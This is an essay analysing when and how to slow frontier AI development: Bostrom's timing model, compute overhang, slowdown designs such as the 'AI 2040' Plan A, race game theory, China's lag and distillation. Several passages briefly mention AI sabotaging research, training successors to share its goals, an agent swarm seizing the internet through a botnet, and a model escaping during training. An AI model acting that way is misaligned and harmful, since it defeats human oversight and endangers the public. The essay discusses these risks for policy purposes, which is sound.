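In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom also favours moving quickly at first and perhaps slowing down later, but mainly for a different reason. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who in his model have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. People who die during a delay lose that chance, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

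In the simplest version that allows for safety progress, the best time to wait before launching is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if people launch the system now, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (2.5%) and *m*₁ after a successful one (about 0.07%). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50% and about eight months for a starting risk of 20%.

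These waits depend heavily on the assumed death rate, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Lowering it from 2.5% to 1% a year raises the best wait for a 50% risk from 9.4 years to about 17.

Bostrom discusses overhang separately from these calculations, in a list of 14 ways that a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. A pause could create a hardware or algorithmic overhang, which would then be released in a world that had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it.

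One can add a crude overhang to Bostrom's model by assuming that it cancels part of the yearly fall in risk. If the starting risk is 50%, cancelling half of the fall shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 8.9, and the overhang has to cancel about 78% of the fall before launching immediately becomes best. If the starting risk is 20%, cancelling less than a tenth of the fall is enough to make launching immediately best. In this model, an overhang is a reason to launch immediately mainly for people who already think the risk is moderate.

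In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best course is then to pause for months or a few years before deploying the system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Few additional chips would accumulate during such a short pause.

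Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. His argument depends on the assumed burst of safety progress and on people's willingness to stop at the right moment. He also cautions that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

### Slowing down without building a reserve

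If spare computing power makes a takeoff more dangerous, people could build AGI before much spare computing power exists or keep that power from accumulating. Altman's premises support either choice.

*We're Not Ready*, a forum post about pausing, warns against temporarily banning large training runs while leaving hardware, algorithms and post-training free to improve. Such a ban might effectively end when developers find a way to scale that it doesn't cover, or when officials accept safeguards that look better than they are. People might also decide that supporters of the pause had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster than it would have been without a ban, and the international race more intense.

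This objection applies to one design for a slowdown. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends mechanisms that officials can adjust as evidence comes in. These mechanisms should slow progress while AI is in the range of capabilities where efforts to reduce risk achieve the most, and they should target the part of AI development that creates the risk.

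Five designs show how much the details matter.

| Design | What it holds back | What keeps growing | What happens if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip production | The number of chips | Algorithms, which developers mostly use as they find them | Developers need years to build new factories |
| A rising ceiling on training runs | The largest training run | Chips, and methods that help only above the ceiling | The largest run can jump to whatever the chips allow |
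| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | Compute for research on capabilities | Chips, and cheaper ways to run models | Developers move chips from customers to research |
| An age limit on models used for AI research | How fast AI can improve AI | Chips, and a limited set of newer models | The newest models start doing research |
| "AI 2040: Plan A" | Algorithms | Chips, and a list of banned algorithms | Each side is meant to destroy the other's newer chips |

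Limits on chip production address Altman's worry most directly, since they reduce both training-compute and run-time overhang. Their weakness is that algorithms can still improve, perhaps in secret. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. But he expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would do less work on capabilities and have less compute for experiments.

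Better algorithms also weaken a ceiling on training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, officials would have to lower the ceiling by two thirds annually to hold effective compute constant. Carlsmith suggests that limits on compute could tighten over time for this reason. But lowering the ceiling while chips accumulate enlarges the training-compute overhang, so officials have to decide whether growth in effective compute or a larger overhang worries them more.

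As a middle course, developers could slow down modestly without enlarging the training-compute overhang by letting the ceiling on training compute rise 2.5x a year, in step with the supply of chips. With algorithms improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow 7.5x a year instead of the recent 15x, which is about a quarter slower in orders of magnitude. The number of copies of a model that developers could run would still grow with the supply of chips.

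### Compute shares and older models

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed several ways for the US government to pace AI development. One is to make developers use at least 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. They would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. This would discourage them from disguising capability research as safety research, because their competitors would benefit too.

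Only 5% of compute would then remain for capabilities work. The group assumes that safety research would indirectly contribute the equivalent of another 5%. Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its compute to training, research and internal work, so cutting that to 5% would be a roughly 13-fold reduction.

The effect would wear off, because customers would keep paying for new chips. If a developer's fleet grew 2.6x a year, as the world's computing capacity has recently, 5% of the fleet would provide as much research compute as the original 66% in about 2.7 years. If the rule collapsed, the developer could increase its research compute 13-fold as soon as it turned customers away. The AI Futures Project recommends that officials adjust the shares based on the measured capabilities of the best models.

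The government could also require developers to use all their compute for outside customers, which would amount to a pause. The group sees this as a stopgap. Developers might generate training data in advance, and their staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, so some kinds of stock could still grow during the pause.

Another proposal is to let developers use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. The delay would also mean that the public could use a new model before it worked on its successor, and that an AI would have to wait longer before it could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

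The stock that builds up under this rule is unusual because it has a limit. However long the rule lasts, developers hold back only the last nine months of models from research. Models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch index, so nine months of progress is 10.5 points. If each point raises research effort by at most about 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, ending the rule would raise it at most about 2.5-fold. This could be an underestimate if the benefit of each point keeps growing. Chips would still accumulate under the rule, but developers could use them for training.

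The AI Futures Project expects that an age limit would allow faster progress at lower capability levels, and slower progress at higher ones, than the minimum shares would. It thinks time is most valuable at the higher levels, because the risk is greater there and more capable models can help with safety research. But an auditor would have to judge whether each use of a model counts as AI research, which is harder than counting chips.

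### Plan A and its reserve of chips

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a more ambitious proposal, Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan bans rapid takeoffs driven by automated research, makes frontier training centres publish their work, lets companies in several countries reach similar levels, and keeps progress reversible.

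Plan A slows algorithmic progress and lets chips accumulate. More compute allows the use of very large models that write out their reasoning in words people can check, whereas smaller, more efficient models might reason in a form that nobody can read. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains that governments would auction permits to limit the growth of computing power and robots. Even so, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040.

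The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a takeoff driven by better software about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, a takeoff that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is very speculative because it extends the rule over four orders of magnitude.

A stock of banned algorithms would build up alongside the chips. Researchers would have to publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could apply all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also be able to start a takeoff of their own.

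How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. People who already expect disaster will see the least added risk from a faster takeoff. But Forethought notes that the extra chips could do great harm if the risk of extinction was otherwise only 10% and a lack of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff.

The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

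Forethought doubts this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and the takeoff could be over by then. The country that cheated could use those days to defend its data centres or copy its new model to a safe place.

Plan A needs China to go through with destroying American data centres, and Forethought worries most that China would choose not to. Fear of retaliation could deter it, as it does between nuclear powers. To prevent rapid rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and the United States would do the same to China. Both countries would lose most of their physical economies.

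The loss would also be unequal. Each country could keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to what it owned before the agreement. Destroying the rest in 2040 would cut China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but people would have to trust AI with a decision meant to protect them from AI.

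An alternative is to restrict chips and factories and let AI advance slowly through better algorithms. A commenter under the group's announcement called a version of this "Plan A*" and guessed that in many cases it could gain 15 to 30 years. However, the more efficient models may be harder to understand, and secret projects can get hold of algorithms more easily than chips. Developers could reduce this second risk by favouring methods that work only at large scale or on their own specialised hardware.

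Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards restricting chips first. If that proves a mistake, governments can allow more factories, though these would take time to build. If they let chips accumulate and regret it, they have to persuade people to destroy extremely valuable property. This is also a reason to doubt Altman's advice to arrive early, because any chips added by hurrying will still be there when somebody decides to slow down.

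## Whether a reckless rival justifies scaling

If one laboratory stops training larger models, a competitor can buy the chips it no longer orders and use the methods it has published. Chips that would sit unused if everyone paused are available to whoever carries on. This is the basis of the rival argument, that a less careful actor will build dangerous AI anyway, so a careful one should build it first.

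The argument needs six premises:

1. The rival will scale whatever the careful actor does.
2. The rival can reach a dangerous level of capability.
3. The rival is less careful.
4. The careful actor's scaling lowers the total risk.
5. This scaling doesn't speed the rival up so much that the benefit disappears.
6. The careful actor will spend its lead on safety.

People often combine the rival argument with the claim that a pause would end in a jump in capability, but the larger and more dangerous the jump, the less ground the pausing country permanently loses. Suppose the United States pauses alone for a year and gives up 14 points of progress on the Epoch index. If its developers can recover 80% of this as soon as they resume, capability jumps by about 11 points and the country ends up only about 3 points behind where it would have been. If they can recover only 20%, the jump is about 3 points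 and the lasting loss is about 11. Both fears are justified together only if the rival gains a decisive advantage before the pausing country resumes, because catching up would then come too late.

### Extinction risks of 50%, 60% and 10%

Carlsmith illustrates the choice with two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the careful country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to rush, the careful country has a strong reason to rush too, because finishing first lowers the risk and gives it more say over the world that survives. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

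To find the point where the balance tips, one has to put a value on each surviving world. Suppose a world led by the careful country is worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, a shared world 0.75, and extinction 0. Suppose also that the careful country always wins if it rushes. If *q* is the probability that the rival rushes, the expected values are

rushing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

holding back: *q* × 0.4 × 0.5 + (1 − *q*) × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 − 0.475*q*

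Holding back is better if *q*, the chance that the rival rushes, is below about 37%. This makes the rival argument fairly strong, because a country that puts the chance at 40% should rush even though it thinks the rival will probably hold back.

But *q* is the probability that the rival rushes *if the careful country holds back*. The rival's behavior while both are racing is poor evidence of *q*, because the rival may also be racing out of fear that the other country will rush.

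The threshold also depends on which country is really more careful. Each may believe that its own AI would carry a 50% risk and the other's 60%, but they can't both be right. If the true risk is 55% whoever builds first, the threshold rises from 37% to 50%.

The assumption that rushing always wins is hard to defend when both countries rush. Two hurried projects may also create two chances of disaster. If both finish and their failures are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. If the careful project fails only in cases where the rival's would fail too, it is 60%. Suppose the risk is 75% and each country has an even chance of finishing first. Rushing against a rival who rushes then yields

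0.25 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.19

Holding back yields 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so it is better even when the rival is certain to rush. The margin is tiny, and at a joint risk of 70% rushing would again be better. The result depends on whether finishing first would stop the other project. If it wouldn't, rushing adds the careful country's risk to the rival's instead of replacing it.

### Two prisoners or two hunters

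Carlsmith thinks the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either can catch a hare alone, so each should go after the stag if the other does, and after a hare otherwise. Similarly, he argues, a country that fears extinction has its own reason to hold back once its rival does.

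The example can produce either game, depending on the values one puts in. The table shows the results for the careful country.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Only the careful country rushes | Only the rival rushes | Both rush | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful country always wins if it rushes | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Do what the rival does |
| If both rush, the risk is 75% and the winner is a coin toss | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.19 | Hold back |
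| As above, but the rival's world is worth 0 and a shared one 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | Rush |

With the values in the last row, the careful country should rush whatever the rival does. If the rival thinks the same way, both rush and each gets 0.125, when each could have had 0.45 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared world is worth the average of the country's own world and the rival's, rushing against a rival who holds back is better than holding back only if the rival's world is worth less than about 11% of the country's own.

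Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how bad the rival's victory would be. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, which favours racing, warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control their own people completely. Anthropic points out that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Carlsmith doubts that advocates of restraint can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarianism. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. If neither government could control it, the winner's politics would matter much less.

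In a stag hunt, expectations can be self-fulfilling. If a government announces that its rival is bound to cheat, it gives the rival a reason to cheat. But Carlsmith also admits that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. The rival argument is about this kind of actor, which neither game describes.

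### How much caution a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which taking more care slows a team down. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it is as good as the team's own success.

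Suppose there are two teams, each knows how strong the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake the leader, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gives up the race as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

*s* = Δ / *e*

with a maximum of 1. If full precautions would cost a team 12 months and the leader is 6 months ahead, Δ is 0.5. With *e* at 1, the leader can afford only half of the full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *e* at 0.5, it can afford all of them.

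This formula assumes that the follower also fears a disaster. A reckless follower takes no precautions, so the leader has to keep its safety below Δ to win, however mild the enmity. In the example with *e* at 0.5, a reckless follower halves the caution the leader can take and still win. A larger lead helps more against such a rival, which supports the rival argument, but only if the leader uses the lead to be careful.

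Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), again up to 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level each one chooses.

Information can also raise the risk. When two teams can see each other's strength, the average lead is μ/3, and average safety falls from μ/(2*e*) to μ/(3*e*) as long as μ is no larger than *e*. A leader who sees a competitor just behind takes hardly any precautions. The model leaves out agreements between the teams. It also leaves out copying, which matters a lot in the race between the United States and China.

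### How far behind China is

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure the gap between two countries. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Most published estimates give the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking gap matters more for a pause.

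According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put the gap at six to seven months. It notes that Epoch AI dates models by their public release, while American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. To account for this, its author would add about two months to the American lead.

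Other reports make the gap sound much smaller. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one from Stanford. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* covers a July estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year.

A model can be seven months behind another and still have a similar score. On the illustrative benchmark described earlier, seven months of progress took a model from 0.4% to 50%, but near the top, seven months would take it from 94% to almost 100%, a gain of only about 6 points. A government therefore can't work out from these percentages how long it could safely wait.

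More recent reports suggest that the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap could reach nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and to train on the output of American models.

Chips seem to be the main constraint on Chinese laboratories. Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that limited compute and capital hold them back. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, examines several advantages that people attribute to China. The country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned from the United States, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87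 still did in 2025.

China can probably still build dangerous AI, though later than the leader. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that within months China will match Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies, so a government that pooled them in one project might close some of the gap.

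### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Chinese developers learn from American models partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges of this kind. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages collected by five firms in five months.

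Distillation works because copying a good answer is much easier than finding one. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, points out that distillation also saves Chinese developers' scarce chips, because American data centres produce the answers. Once one Chinese developer's model has a new skill, others can distil it from that model.

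ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, a follower can copy methods that others have shown to work, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for far less.

ChinaTalk builds on an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk also includes the other ways China benefits from following American laboratories closely, and concludes that without all of these benefits, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

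Some people who are most worried about China say much the same. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. If China advances largely by copying, its speed depends on what Americans do, and American scaling speeds it up. The rival argument has to deny this effect or show that something outweighs it. MTS Live's *America First* draws the natural conclusion that slowing the best American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it calls this speculation.

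China has also followed American work in choosing its goals. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* thought that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told the company's AI researchers not to distil other companies' models, because distilling could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake them.

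The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fails if American laboratories pause, because a skier would stop with the boat, while Chinese laboratories would still make some progress on their own. They have talented researchers, and AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in work on efficiency. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* adds that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, so Chinese progress can't consist entirely of copying.

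American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, the American lead should grow. But an American pause would then do less to slow China, because China would already have learned to manage without new American models.

### How long the United States could wait

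The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the raw American lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If China needs 12 months to make 7 months of American progress, it would move at about 58% of the American pace during the halt.

This suggests a simple way to compare a halt with a slowdown. Let *L* be the lead in months, *v* China's speed without new American models to copy, and *f* the speed of American progress after the slowdown, both as fractions of the present American pace. If *v* is larger than *f*, then

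months until the lead is gone = *L* / (*v* − *f*)

The table uses a lead of seven months.

| China's speed | The United States halts | The United States continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 28 months |
| 58% | 12 months | About 7 years |

The seven-year figure in the last row is too optimistic, because American companies at half speed would still produce new models for China to learn from. If this raised China's speed to 75%, the lead would last 28 months. Even so, a partial slowdown could last much longer than a halt. The AI Futures Project, however, thinks that pacing by the United States alone could gain a year or so at most.

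ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' compute or methods would take away a sizeable part of their lead but probably not all of it. Capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so cutting compute reduces capability less than proportionally. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving shortens the lead by about a quarter, or 3¼ months. A 13-fold cut in research compute, which the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum shares could amount to, would shorten it by about 12 months, nearly the whole lead, although the loss would take time to build up.

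If the United States paused alone, it could speed up again before China overtook it. The overhang would help, because American companies would still have their chips and could move them from serving customers back to research. This reserve makes pausing alone less risky, though it also makes a sudden end to the pause dangerous. If a rival's progress forces the pause to end, developers will be in a hurry, and officials will have little chance to release the reserve in stages.

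ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring laboratories to test new models for longer before release. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months for something new to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. But capabilities inside American laboratories would keep growing. The delay would give people more time to prepare for a public release, but it would do little about a model that escapes during training.

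Theft could erase the lead. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from secure against a major power's intelligence service, so China might acquire superhuman AI right after the United States built it. A country that slowed down to improve its security could end up with a larger lead when it matters most.

### The case for racing

American officials have mostly treated the rival argument as settled. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that Trump called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

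Companies that benefit from this view have also promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America must win "the AI war". The companies' interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents can pursue a goal nobody gave it. He fears that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers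 from the weaker models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. But he warns, in a passage Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

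Amodei is right that the lead limits what one country can do alone. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, a complete American halt would use up the lead in about a year, the bottom of the range he hopes for. A much longer delay would require slowing development instead of halting it, or some cooperation from China.

A lead of several months also matters more when progress is faster. Seven months equals about 8 points on the Epoch index at the present pace, and would equal about 16 at twice that pace. If automated research makes progress much faster, a country that starts a few months late could fall far behind. This is probably the best reason to take the argument about a reckless rival seriously, although faster progress would also give the leader less time to notice its mistakes.

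Advocates of racing can agree that a lead should be used to improve safety. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that every month of lead will matter for safety, and that the risk is greatest when two sides are nearly even and neither dares to be careful. Bostrom suggests spending a lead on extra precautions, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The leader can do this without anyone else's consent.

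A government with a lead in AI may never use it to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". If a larger lead is always better, there is never a good time to give some of it up, and Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. The United States could avoid this by deciding in advance what lead would be enough and what its companies would do with the time. Without such a commitment, the premise that the lead will improve safety is unsupported.

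It is also not clear that China would refuse to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to keep China down. The attack is a bad sign for cooperation, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer that treated both sides alike, because Amodei's essay also asks democracies to keep their lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe.

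The rival argument applies far more to a unilateral halt than to most of what safety advocates ask for. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that their concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. It notes that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI asking for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Someone can therefore accept that America shouldn't stop alone and still support safety rules at home and negotiations abroad.

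### Rival companies

Companies' leads over one another are much shorter than America's lead over China. In September 2026, the two best models were two points apart on the Epoch index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. By the formula Δ/*e*, a company with such a short lead can't be very cautious and stay ahead unless its competitors are careful too.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in a way that fits this model. The policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its AI systems become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

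A reasonable defence of this change is that when one company drops out, the others continue to create the risk it wanted to avoid, and it may lose its influence over them. Carlsmith replies in part that a company that has dropped out can still do safety research and share it with everyone. But if all the leading companies adopted Anthropic's new condition, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and stayed near the front of the field, which suggests that a company can pause briefly even in a close race without falling far behind.

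A government can stop a company's domestic rivals in ways it can't stop foreign ones. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about rules that would require every company in a country to convince a neutral third party that its next step is safe. Under such a rule, a careful company would lose little ground to a reckless one, because both would have to meet the same standard. So a company that scales only because of its domestic competitors has good reason to want the rule.

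Voluntary agreements are more fragile. The AI Futures Project suggests that if all companies trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down in small steps, each responding to the others. But a single company could break the arrangement and restart the race. Amodei adds that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Anthropic could commit to embedded evaluators on its own, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit them too. Evaluators can check whether companies keep a promise to slow down, but neither company has bound the other to be cautious.
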